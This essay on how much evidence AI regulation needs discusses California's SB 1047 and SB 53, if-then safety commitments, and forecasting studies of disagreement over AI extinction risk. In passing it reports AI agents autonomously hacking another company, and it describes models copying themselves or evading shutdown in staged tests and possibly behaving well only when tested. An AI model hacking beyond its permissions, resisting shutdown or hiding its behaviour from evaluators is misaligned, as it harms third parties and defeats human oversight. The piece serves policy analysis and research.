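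Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had better evidence of the risk than the number of safe landings. The disaster began when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Seals had been damaged on all four earlier flights where they were at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting. They had not compared seal damage with temperature across all the flights, and managers found their case inconclusive. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been made to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

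The Challenger disaster shows why people shouldn't infer safety from a run of successes. There was evidence of the danger, though, and a closer look at it would have supported the engineers who opposed the launch. Requiring proof that the launch was safe would also have helped their case, because nobody could have shown that the seals were safe at a temperature far below any they had flown in.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

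Companies have often asked for more evidence to delay rules they didn't want. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a quiz in which readers guess who made each of three statements, which is quite hard to do. In one, a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time." The third comes from the Lofgren letter against SB 1047.

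The resemblance is striking, but the two historical cases went wrong in different ways. By 1965, large studies in Britain and America had found far more lung cancer among smokers, and in 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused the disease in men. Congress therefore had reasonably positive evidence. The doctor's principle was sound, but he was wrong to suggest that the evidence didn't meet it.

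Climate change is a better argument against the principle itself. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was certain that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but expected to need a decade or more to detect the warming unequivocally in the temperature record. Someone who insisted on observed damage could honestly have said that the evidence was incomplete. That standard was too high because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so waiting made the problem worse.

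Neither case shows that people who ask for more evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the warnings were correct. In Mazur's study of 31 controversies, 13 warnings proved false, and people were right to ask for more proof in those cases. A company that faces expensive rules will ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous, so we can infer very little about the danger from its request.

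Conflicts of interest don't make the principle false either. Casper and colleagues found that 5 of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal had industry ties that the article had not disclosed. A note was later added to the article saying that several had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about these ties, which are a good reason to check any factual claims in the article.

A useful test of someone who wants more evidence is whether they have said how much would be enough and are helping to collect it. Tobacco companies did badly on both counts. They called every new study inconclusive and hid some of their own research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to think that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". That may be a fair description of his old employer, but it isn't true of every demand for proof.

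Bommasani and his co-authors do better. They called for incident reporting, outside testing and a registry of models, but didn't make clear what regulators should do about any of these or how much evidence would be enough. Their first milestone was a classification of AI risks, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, arguably existed already. But one of the 17 authors, Alondra Nelson, was among four experts who advised on California's proposals for mandatory AI safety standards in November 2026, so the principle evidently didn't commit her to endless delay.

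### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues narrow the disagreement by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules straight away, because these produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 suggestions include registering powerful models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

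A government can need more evidence to restrict a technology than to require reports about it. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a restriction that costs $10 billion would prevent it. The expected benefit is only $5 billion, so the government shouldn't impose the restriction yet. Now suppose a reporting rule costs $100 million and has an 80% chance of revealing a real danger in time to prevent the loss. There is a 4% chance (5% × 80%) that the danger is real and the reports reveal it. The government would then impose the restriction, for a net gain of $90 billion. The reporting rule is therefore worth $3.6 billion on average, or 36 times its cost.

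False alarms make the reporting rule less valuable, but it can still be worth having even with quite a few of them. If the reports wrongly indicated danger for a tenth of harmless technologies, the government would have a 9.5% chance of wasting $10 billion, but the rule would still be worth about $2.65 billion. If the reports had only a 1% chance of revealing a real danger, however, the rule would be worth at most $45 million, less than half its cost. The rule would be worth nothing if the government would do the same thing whatever it learned.

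Critics usually object that such rules burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Critics also object that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that evidence-based policy is supposed to work that way.

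These are good replies about paperwork, but outside testing can be more intrusive, because testers with full access to a model may leak it or have it stolen from them. A process rule can also become a restriction. If a company can't release a model until an inspector approves it, the inspector is in effect issuing licences, and people like Ball have the same reasons to object as to any other licence.

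### What the rules had produced by late 2026

California adopted this approach after the veto. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 colleagues, presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, was on the report's advisory group.

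Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of events that kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

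The law's first big test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Pho, the state said that the attack didn't meet the threshold for a report. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments to the bill had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Nobody was hurt in the attack, which may explain the state's position. In effect, a law meant to produce early evidence had kept part of the old requirement to wait for harm.

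SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of serious harm. According to the bill's text on LegiPlex, outside auditors would also have started annual checks in January 2026, though nobody knows whether they would have noticed the problem.

People learned about the attack anyway, partly because OpenAI published an account of it and let outside investigators in. That evidence changed several decisions. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents hacking other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. The order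 asks for advice on outside audits and a kill switch, both of which SB 1047 would have required, and on making loss-of-control incidents reportable.

The resulting proposals, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further and would have the state set mandatory standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and restrict how AI is used to design its own successors. None of this is law yet, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January. California has also sued OpenAI over the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

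A supporter of the veto could say that this is how a high standard of evidence should work. Newsom waited, evidence arrived without any deaths, and he changed his mind. A critic could answer that he was lucky, because the first serious incident might have been much worse. Both would have to admit that the reporting duty contributed very little.

Other parts of SB 53 may have done more. Because developers must publish their commitments, outsiders can check whether they keep them. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The copy of the bill published by the law firm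 Sidley lets developers submit these summaries confidentially, so officials may have learned things that the public can't see.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted 9 of their 15 suggestions, including incident reporting, while the United States had adopted only one at federal level, creating a government institute for AI safety. The EU's rules have had little time to influence decisions, since the European Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act only on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. US federal policy was still largely voluntary in October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory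 framework from President Trump, amid reports of a federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

### Commitments triggered by a finding

Evidence is more likely to change a decision if people agree beforehand what they will do about it. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government names a possible finding and the precaution it will take in response. Many AI companies have made such commitments in their safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

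Some of these commitments have changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. The company's tests had not shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but they had not ruled it out either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards for the same reason that year. If the companies had promised to act only on proof of danger, the same test results would not have required them to add safeguards.

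People with very different views can agree to an if-then commitment without settling how likely its condition is to be met. Suppose a precaution would cost $10 billion, but is required only if a certain test result appears. A sceptic who gives that result a 2% chance puts the expected cost at $200 million, which may seem a fair price for an agreement. A worried person who gives it a 60% chance expects the precaution to be in place when people need it.

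Sceptics and worried people have to agree that the test's result would mean something. A sceptic may reject the test because she expects a false alarm, and a worried person may reject it because he expects a capable model to recognise the test and behave well. A company can weaken a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, which is a reason to write the trigger for action into law. But a law is harder to correct if the test turns out to be bad, so legislators could require a review of the test every year or two while leaving the duty to act in place.

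## What happened when sceptics and worried experts worked together

An if-then commitment needs a finding that sceptics and worried people would both take seriously, and it isn't obvious that one exists. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has looked for one. It first ran a large tournament on threats to humanity, then had a small group of sceptics and worried people spend two months working out why they disagreed about AI.

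### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. The 172 questions ranged from technical progress over the next few years to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

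Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the two groups worked in mixed teams. Finally, they discussed their forecasts after reading another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize for it, so on distant questions the institute rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

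*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for other causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, but the gap was much wider for AI. Experts may give higher estimates because they know more about these dangers, or because people who already think a danger is large are more likely to study it.

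Neither group persuaded the other much, even with months of discussion and money for good arguments. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb it. One participant noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another thought that people put less effort into the team discussions as the tournament went on. The institute designed its second study partly to find out whether these critics were right.

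### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The second study, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find or test what divides them. The institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. It also chose 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

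Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was stricter than Carlsmith's. It required human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a world in which eight billion people lived comfortably under AI systems they couldn't control.

The sceptics read a series of essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously, and most attended three sessions with experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum when an argument became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

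| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. Even the small change in the medians probably overstates how much the participants persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose.

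Scholars in other adversarial collaborations report somewhat more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists in these projects usually run an experiment together and learn something new from it, whereas the sceptics and worried experts had only each other's arguments, which most of them had probably heard before in some form.

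### Whether they had understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first, which Alexander had suggested, was that the groups had misunderstood each other. If so, people who spent dozens of hours on the subject should have come to agree more.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group named points the other had made itself. The concerned participants said sceptics think that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every last person is very hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave as the other side's arguments that AI has progressed faster than people predicted, that companies have reasons to be careless, and that alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is a hard technical problem.

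Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that the need to be careful about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, was a good argument for concern. Most concerned participants didn't need that argument, because they didn't think the danger was unlikely.

People can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. The report's summary calls the evidence against blaming the disagreement on misunderstanding "moderate", while its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" seems right, but the result still makes it hard to believe that a proper explanation of the problem would change sceptics' minds.

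### How to value a crux

Another possible explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen soon. In that case they should be able to find a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidates. Participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, spending about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. All but one would have an answer by around 2030.

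Write U for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and C for a "yes" to the crux. Each participant gave P(C) and P(U given C). The researchers worked out the remaining number from a rule that any consistent set of beliefs must obey:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter to a person's forecast on U. An event that would terrify someone is a poor crux if she is sure it won't happen. The value of information combines both requirements and is the amount by which a person expects her logarithmic score on U to improve if she learns the answer to C.

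Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. By the rule above, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Her expected scores are:

- Without the answer: 0.20 × ln 0.20 + 0.80 × ln 0.80 = −0.5004
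- If the answer is yes: 0.28 × ln 0.28 + 0.72 × ln 0.72 = −0.5930
- If the answer is no: 0.157 × ln 0.157 + 0.843 × ln 0.843 = −0.4345
- On average, with the answer: 0.35 × (−0.5930) + 0.65 × (−0.4345) = −0.4900

A "yes" would leave her less certain than before and worsen her expected score, but a "no" would improve it enough that the crux is worth 0.0104 to her on average. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would bring her score to zero, an improvement of 0.5004. The crux is worth about 2% of that.

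The percentage is more useful than the raw value for comparing people. Someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even learning the answer for sure would have a raw value of only about 0.008 for her.

By this measure Alice's crux is fairly good. Each participant's own best question was worth a median of 5% of a crystal ball in the concerned group and 10% among sceptics. Six questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. People argue a lot about both, but learning the answers would apparently do little to change these participants' views on extinction.

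### The best short-term crux

A crux can be valuable to two people without bringing their views closer, since it may shift those views in opposite directions or shift only one of them. The researchers therefore also estimated how much each question would narrow the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

For 49 of the 121 pairs, the best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. That count combines a quick version of the question and a longer one. No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs.

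Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases), were the pair in the middle of the ranking. Blake put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. Combining their estimates gives a 22% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. The best question anyone could find would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

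Even this narrowing depends on whose probability one uses. It comes from Blake's belief that a "no" is more likely than Yael thought. If "yes" has a 31.5% chance, as Yael believed, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. This is because a consistent person can't expect new evidence to move her own estimate in a particular direction; if she did, she should change it now. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

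A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but both agree that it is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that transformation will happen, so finding out would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The 22 participants found no crux like this, so different expectations about the next few years probably explain only a small part of their dispute.

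Answers to the METR question give some indication of what evidence each side wants to see. The median sceptic thought a "yes" only 1% likely, but would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold in response, from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant thought a "yes" 25% likely, and would have lowered their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if 2030 passed without one. On average, then, the groups would converge mainly because the answer was "no" and the concerned group lowered its estimate slightly.

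The least helpful question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the danger by 2030. If they had, the concerned group's median estimate would have fallen to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed theirs at all. Sceptics would have learned more from superforecasters becoming worried. Participants probably saw a change of mind among people whose judgement they trust as a sign that something convincing had happened, rather than as something to copy. They could easily imagine the other side changing its mind for bad reasons.

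All these numbers are fragile. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much bigger than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, below where they had started, perhaps because they had thought more about how governments would react. One participant still said 90%, and another said 6%. People should have at least an hour to consider a crux before their estimates are used to build a policy on it.

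### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The researchers asked how likely AI was to lead to at least one of three bad outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
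| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

The two groups disagreed about how soon this would give machines control. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics thought that the last few percent of tasks might stay out of reach for a long time, as they have for self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

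The two groups agree less than the 30% and 40% suggest, because those figures cover a very mixed list of outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that an AI system would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the median was 2% in the concerned group and 4% among the sceptics. The sceptics' 30% may therefore mostly reflect the risk of misery, while the concerned group's 40% may mostly reflect the risk of death. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, as many participants said.

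Still, it is hard to call these sceptics complacent given the table. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". By the simple C/L test, that is right for any precaution cheap enough to pass at 1%, but not for the very expensive precautions that people argue about most.

Agreement about an event also didn't guarantee agreement about what it would mean. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. The concerned group itself split six to five. Some participants took the growth as a sign that people could control very powerful systems,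 and others as a sign that such systems had arrived.

### Different trust in long arguments

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about how to reason in general. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories rarely predict the future. Blake told a concerned participant that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with several steps, and thought that base rates were a poor guide to something as new as AI.

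Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines much cleverer than themselves, given that so many large mammals had died out after humans reached their continents.

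A concerned participant with the alias Teshi gave the clearest account of the difference between the two groups. Sceptics list what has to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list what has to go right for it to survive. Each group multiplies the probabilities on its list, so sceptics get a small chance of extinction and concerned participants get a small chance of survival. The two lists are the two ways of writing out Carlsmith's argument.

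Attitudes to long arguments could just as easily be a result of the disagreement about AI as a cause of it. People who expect a break with the past have few precedents to cite, so they have to argue from causes, while people who expect things to carry on as usual can cite a long record and therefore have good reason to favour that kind of evidence.

The participants' own arguments suggest that this is at least part of the explanation, because both groups switched methods when it suited them. Concerned participants appealed to trends in computing power and to the record of extinct mammals. Sceptics, in turn, argued from theory about things nobody has observed. They said that violence has serious drawbacks for an AI system, that only a small share of its possible goals would require killing everyone, and that AI systems might stop each other from building deadly rivals.

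A better test would put the same people into a dispute where the AI sceptics are the ones predicting a break with the past. If they still distrusted long arguments, the difference in method would look more like a cause of the disagreement about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying other debates next. They also wonder whether personality plays a part. The sceptics met deadlines and answered email more reliably, which may reflect conscientiousness, or may be because they were paid by the hour for work they enjoyed.

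### Weaknesses in the design

The researchers acknowledge that twenty-two people are too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably. They also found that people within each group disagreed a lot about what the cruxes would show, so the study probably included more than two points of view.

More importantly, the institute picked participants because they disagreed strongly, which makes the gap look wider than it would in a random sample of experts. The sceptics had also just spent months in a tournament where they met many arguments for taking extinction seriously, and their estimates at the end were below 1%. People chosen in this way are likely to be hard to persuade, so their failure to change their views in 2023 is weak evidence about how a sceptic new to the subject would react.

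Recruiting through Open Philanthropy probably had a similar effect on the concerned group. The foundation has long funded work on AI risk, so its staff would tend to know people who share its way of thinking about the problem. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so the study mostly compared generalists with specialists. A sceptical AI researcher such as Yann LeCun might have found quite different cruxes, and the concerned group couldn't have dismissed him as someone who didn't know the field.

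The unequal effort also limits the study's conclusions. The sceptics spent more than twice as many hours on it as the concerned group, partly because they did reading and discussion meant to acquaint them with the case for concern. The concerned group did no equivalent work on the case against. The study was therefore a decent test of whether learning the other side's arguments would change sceptics' minds, but a weaker test of whether it would change the minds of worried people.

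### How the tournament's forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

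| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. It came in July 2025.

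The experts' forecasts were better on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of system improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Any one of them alone gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 in the experts' favour, which is modest evidence that these experts better understood how fast AI was progressing.

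The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. On these AI and climate technology questions, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so they were less wrong only when change came quickly.

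Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or assuming that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. The result gives some support to relying on the historical record, though the AI questions show how that approach might fail.

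### What the scores say about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these scores don't yet show that either the worried or the calm forecasters are more accurate. The test wasn't very powerful, since it used only 38 questions and most of them had little to do with extinction. It also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to extraordinary ones.

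A sceptic who has underestimated AI should still raise her long-term estimate somewhat, because several sceptics in the 2023 study relied on the claim that 2100 is too soon. How much depends on the rest of her argument. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that AI will be capable of killing everyone by 2100, and a 1% chance that it will do so if it is capable. Her estimate is 0.1%. If faster progress persuades her to double the first number, her estimate rises to 0.2%. Even if she becomes certain that AI will have that capability, it rises only to 1%, far below the concerned group's 20%.

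To move closer to the concerned group's view, a sceptic would have to change her mind about what goals an advanced AI system would have and whether people could stop it. Benchmark scores provide almost no evidence on either question. The concerned group can fairly claim to have been less surprised by the speed of AI progress, but that doesn't show that they are right about its consequences.

### Whether any cruxes have come due early

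Most of the 2023 cruxes have a 2030 deadline, but many could resolve as "yes" sooner. One was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem from a short list, which included the Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems that were unsolved in 2023. For a "yes", a panel from Open Philanthropy would have to judge that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI system.

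The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics evidently didn't expect less of AI on every question. Neither group thought the answer would matter much. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no". The median sceptic's would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no".

Participants made those forecasts in ten minutes, and people often react to a real event differently from how they said they would. For example, concerned participants had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers had become interested. Asking the same 22 people what they think now would be easy.

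It can also be hard to tell whether a crux has been resolved. One was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, and hacking on the system's own initiative is among the behaviours that qualify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something very similar. The answer then depends on whether OpenAI's response counts as disabling the system or only as stopping a task that had gone wrong. The sceptics had put the chance of a "yes" at 5% and the concerned group at 30%, so each side would have a reason to prefer a different reading.

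The METR question is harder to satisfy. An evaluator has to conclude that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, in the real world or in tests very close to it. An attack by agents on another company's computers doesn't establish that. The tournament also has a question, due in 2030, on whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

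## Other methods for finding and narrowing a disagreement

The median sceptic in the 2023 study spent 80 hours on it, and few people who disagree about a technology will spend that long. There are quicker methods, though hardly anyone has tested whether they work. Some take two people an afternoon, and others need only a record of what the disputants have said.

### Double crux

Double crux is a kind of conversation for two people who disagree and are both willing to be wrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches it. The two people look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that could change either person's mind about the first. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, gives the steps roughly as follows:

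1. Find a disagreement.
2. Make it specific, preferably by asking what someone should do in a particular case.
3. Look for your own cruxes, and compare them with the other person's.
4. Imagine learning the answer to a shared crux, and check that it really would change your mind.
5. Repeat with the new statement until it feels like the core of the issue.

Two people have narrowed their disagreement when they accept the same if-then statements. For example, both might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They can then look into whether uniforms prevent bullying.

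Suppose Ruth thinks her country should pass a law next year requiring AI companies to get a licence before they release a powerful model, and Sam disagrees. Ruth would drop the idea if she thought models wouldn't resist being shut down, and Sam would support it if he thought they would. This looks like a double crux. But when they imagine evidence that would settle the question, Ruth pictures a laboratory test in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced and tries to copy itself elsewhere. Sam says this result wouldn't change his mind, because the researchers designed the test to provoke that behaviour. They could agree on every detail of the test and still disagree about the law, because their crux is a rule of evidence, namely whether behaviour in a staged test can justify a law.

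In the next round, Sam explains that he distrusts staged tests because he thinks models seldom behave the same way in ordinary use. They can check this by listing the behaviors that staged tests revealed three years ago and counting how many have since occurred outside the laboratory. They agree that staged tests should count as evidence if at least half have, and shouldn't if fewer than a tenth have. If Sam had instead said that a government may restrict people only after someone has been harmed, counting would not have helped, because that is a political principle.

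Real disputes get stuck at the same point. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised the case for an AI catastrophe, and one reader objected to the "insistence that only a certain form of evidence" would count.

Comparing probabilities can test whether someone has found a real crux. If Ruth's support for the law depends on her belief that models will resist being shut down, she can't be more confident in the law than in that belief. If she is 90% sure of the law and only 60% sure that models will resist, she must think there is at least a 30% chance that the law is right and models won't resist. She therefore has other reasons for supporting the law, and Sam could persuade her that models won't resist without changing her mind about it. Views about extinction probably also rest on many reasons, since even the best short-term crux in the 2023 study would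 have narrowed the typical gap by only about 5%.

Sabien admits that the method "has yet to receive formal study". Dan, a CFAR staff member, has published figures from its workshops, where pairs tried the method for about 20 minutes with instructors nearby. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of their conversation 8.08 out of 10 on average, and the others rated theirs 7.56. People who choose to attend such a workshop probably enjoy this kind of conversation anyway. The figures include no comparison group and don't show whether anyone ended up closer to the truth.

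*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes an experiment to test whether double crux helps people reach the right answer. Pairs of strangers who disagree about a question with a definite answer would talk for at least half an hour. Some would get no advice, some would get general advice about good conversations, and some would learn double crux. The researcher would measure how far each person moved towards the right answer. Someone whose confidence in it rose from 25% to 50% would have moved from odds of 1:3 to 1:1, as if she had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The comparison with the general-advice group matters most, because double crux may work only by making people polite and curious. The paper reports no results from this experiment.

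### The ideological Turing test

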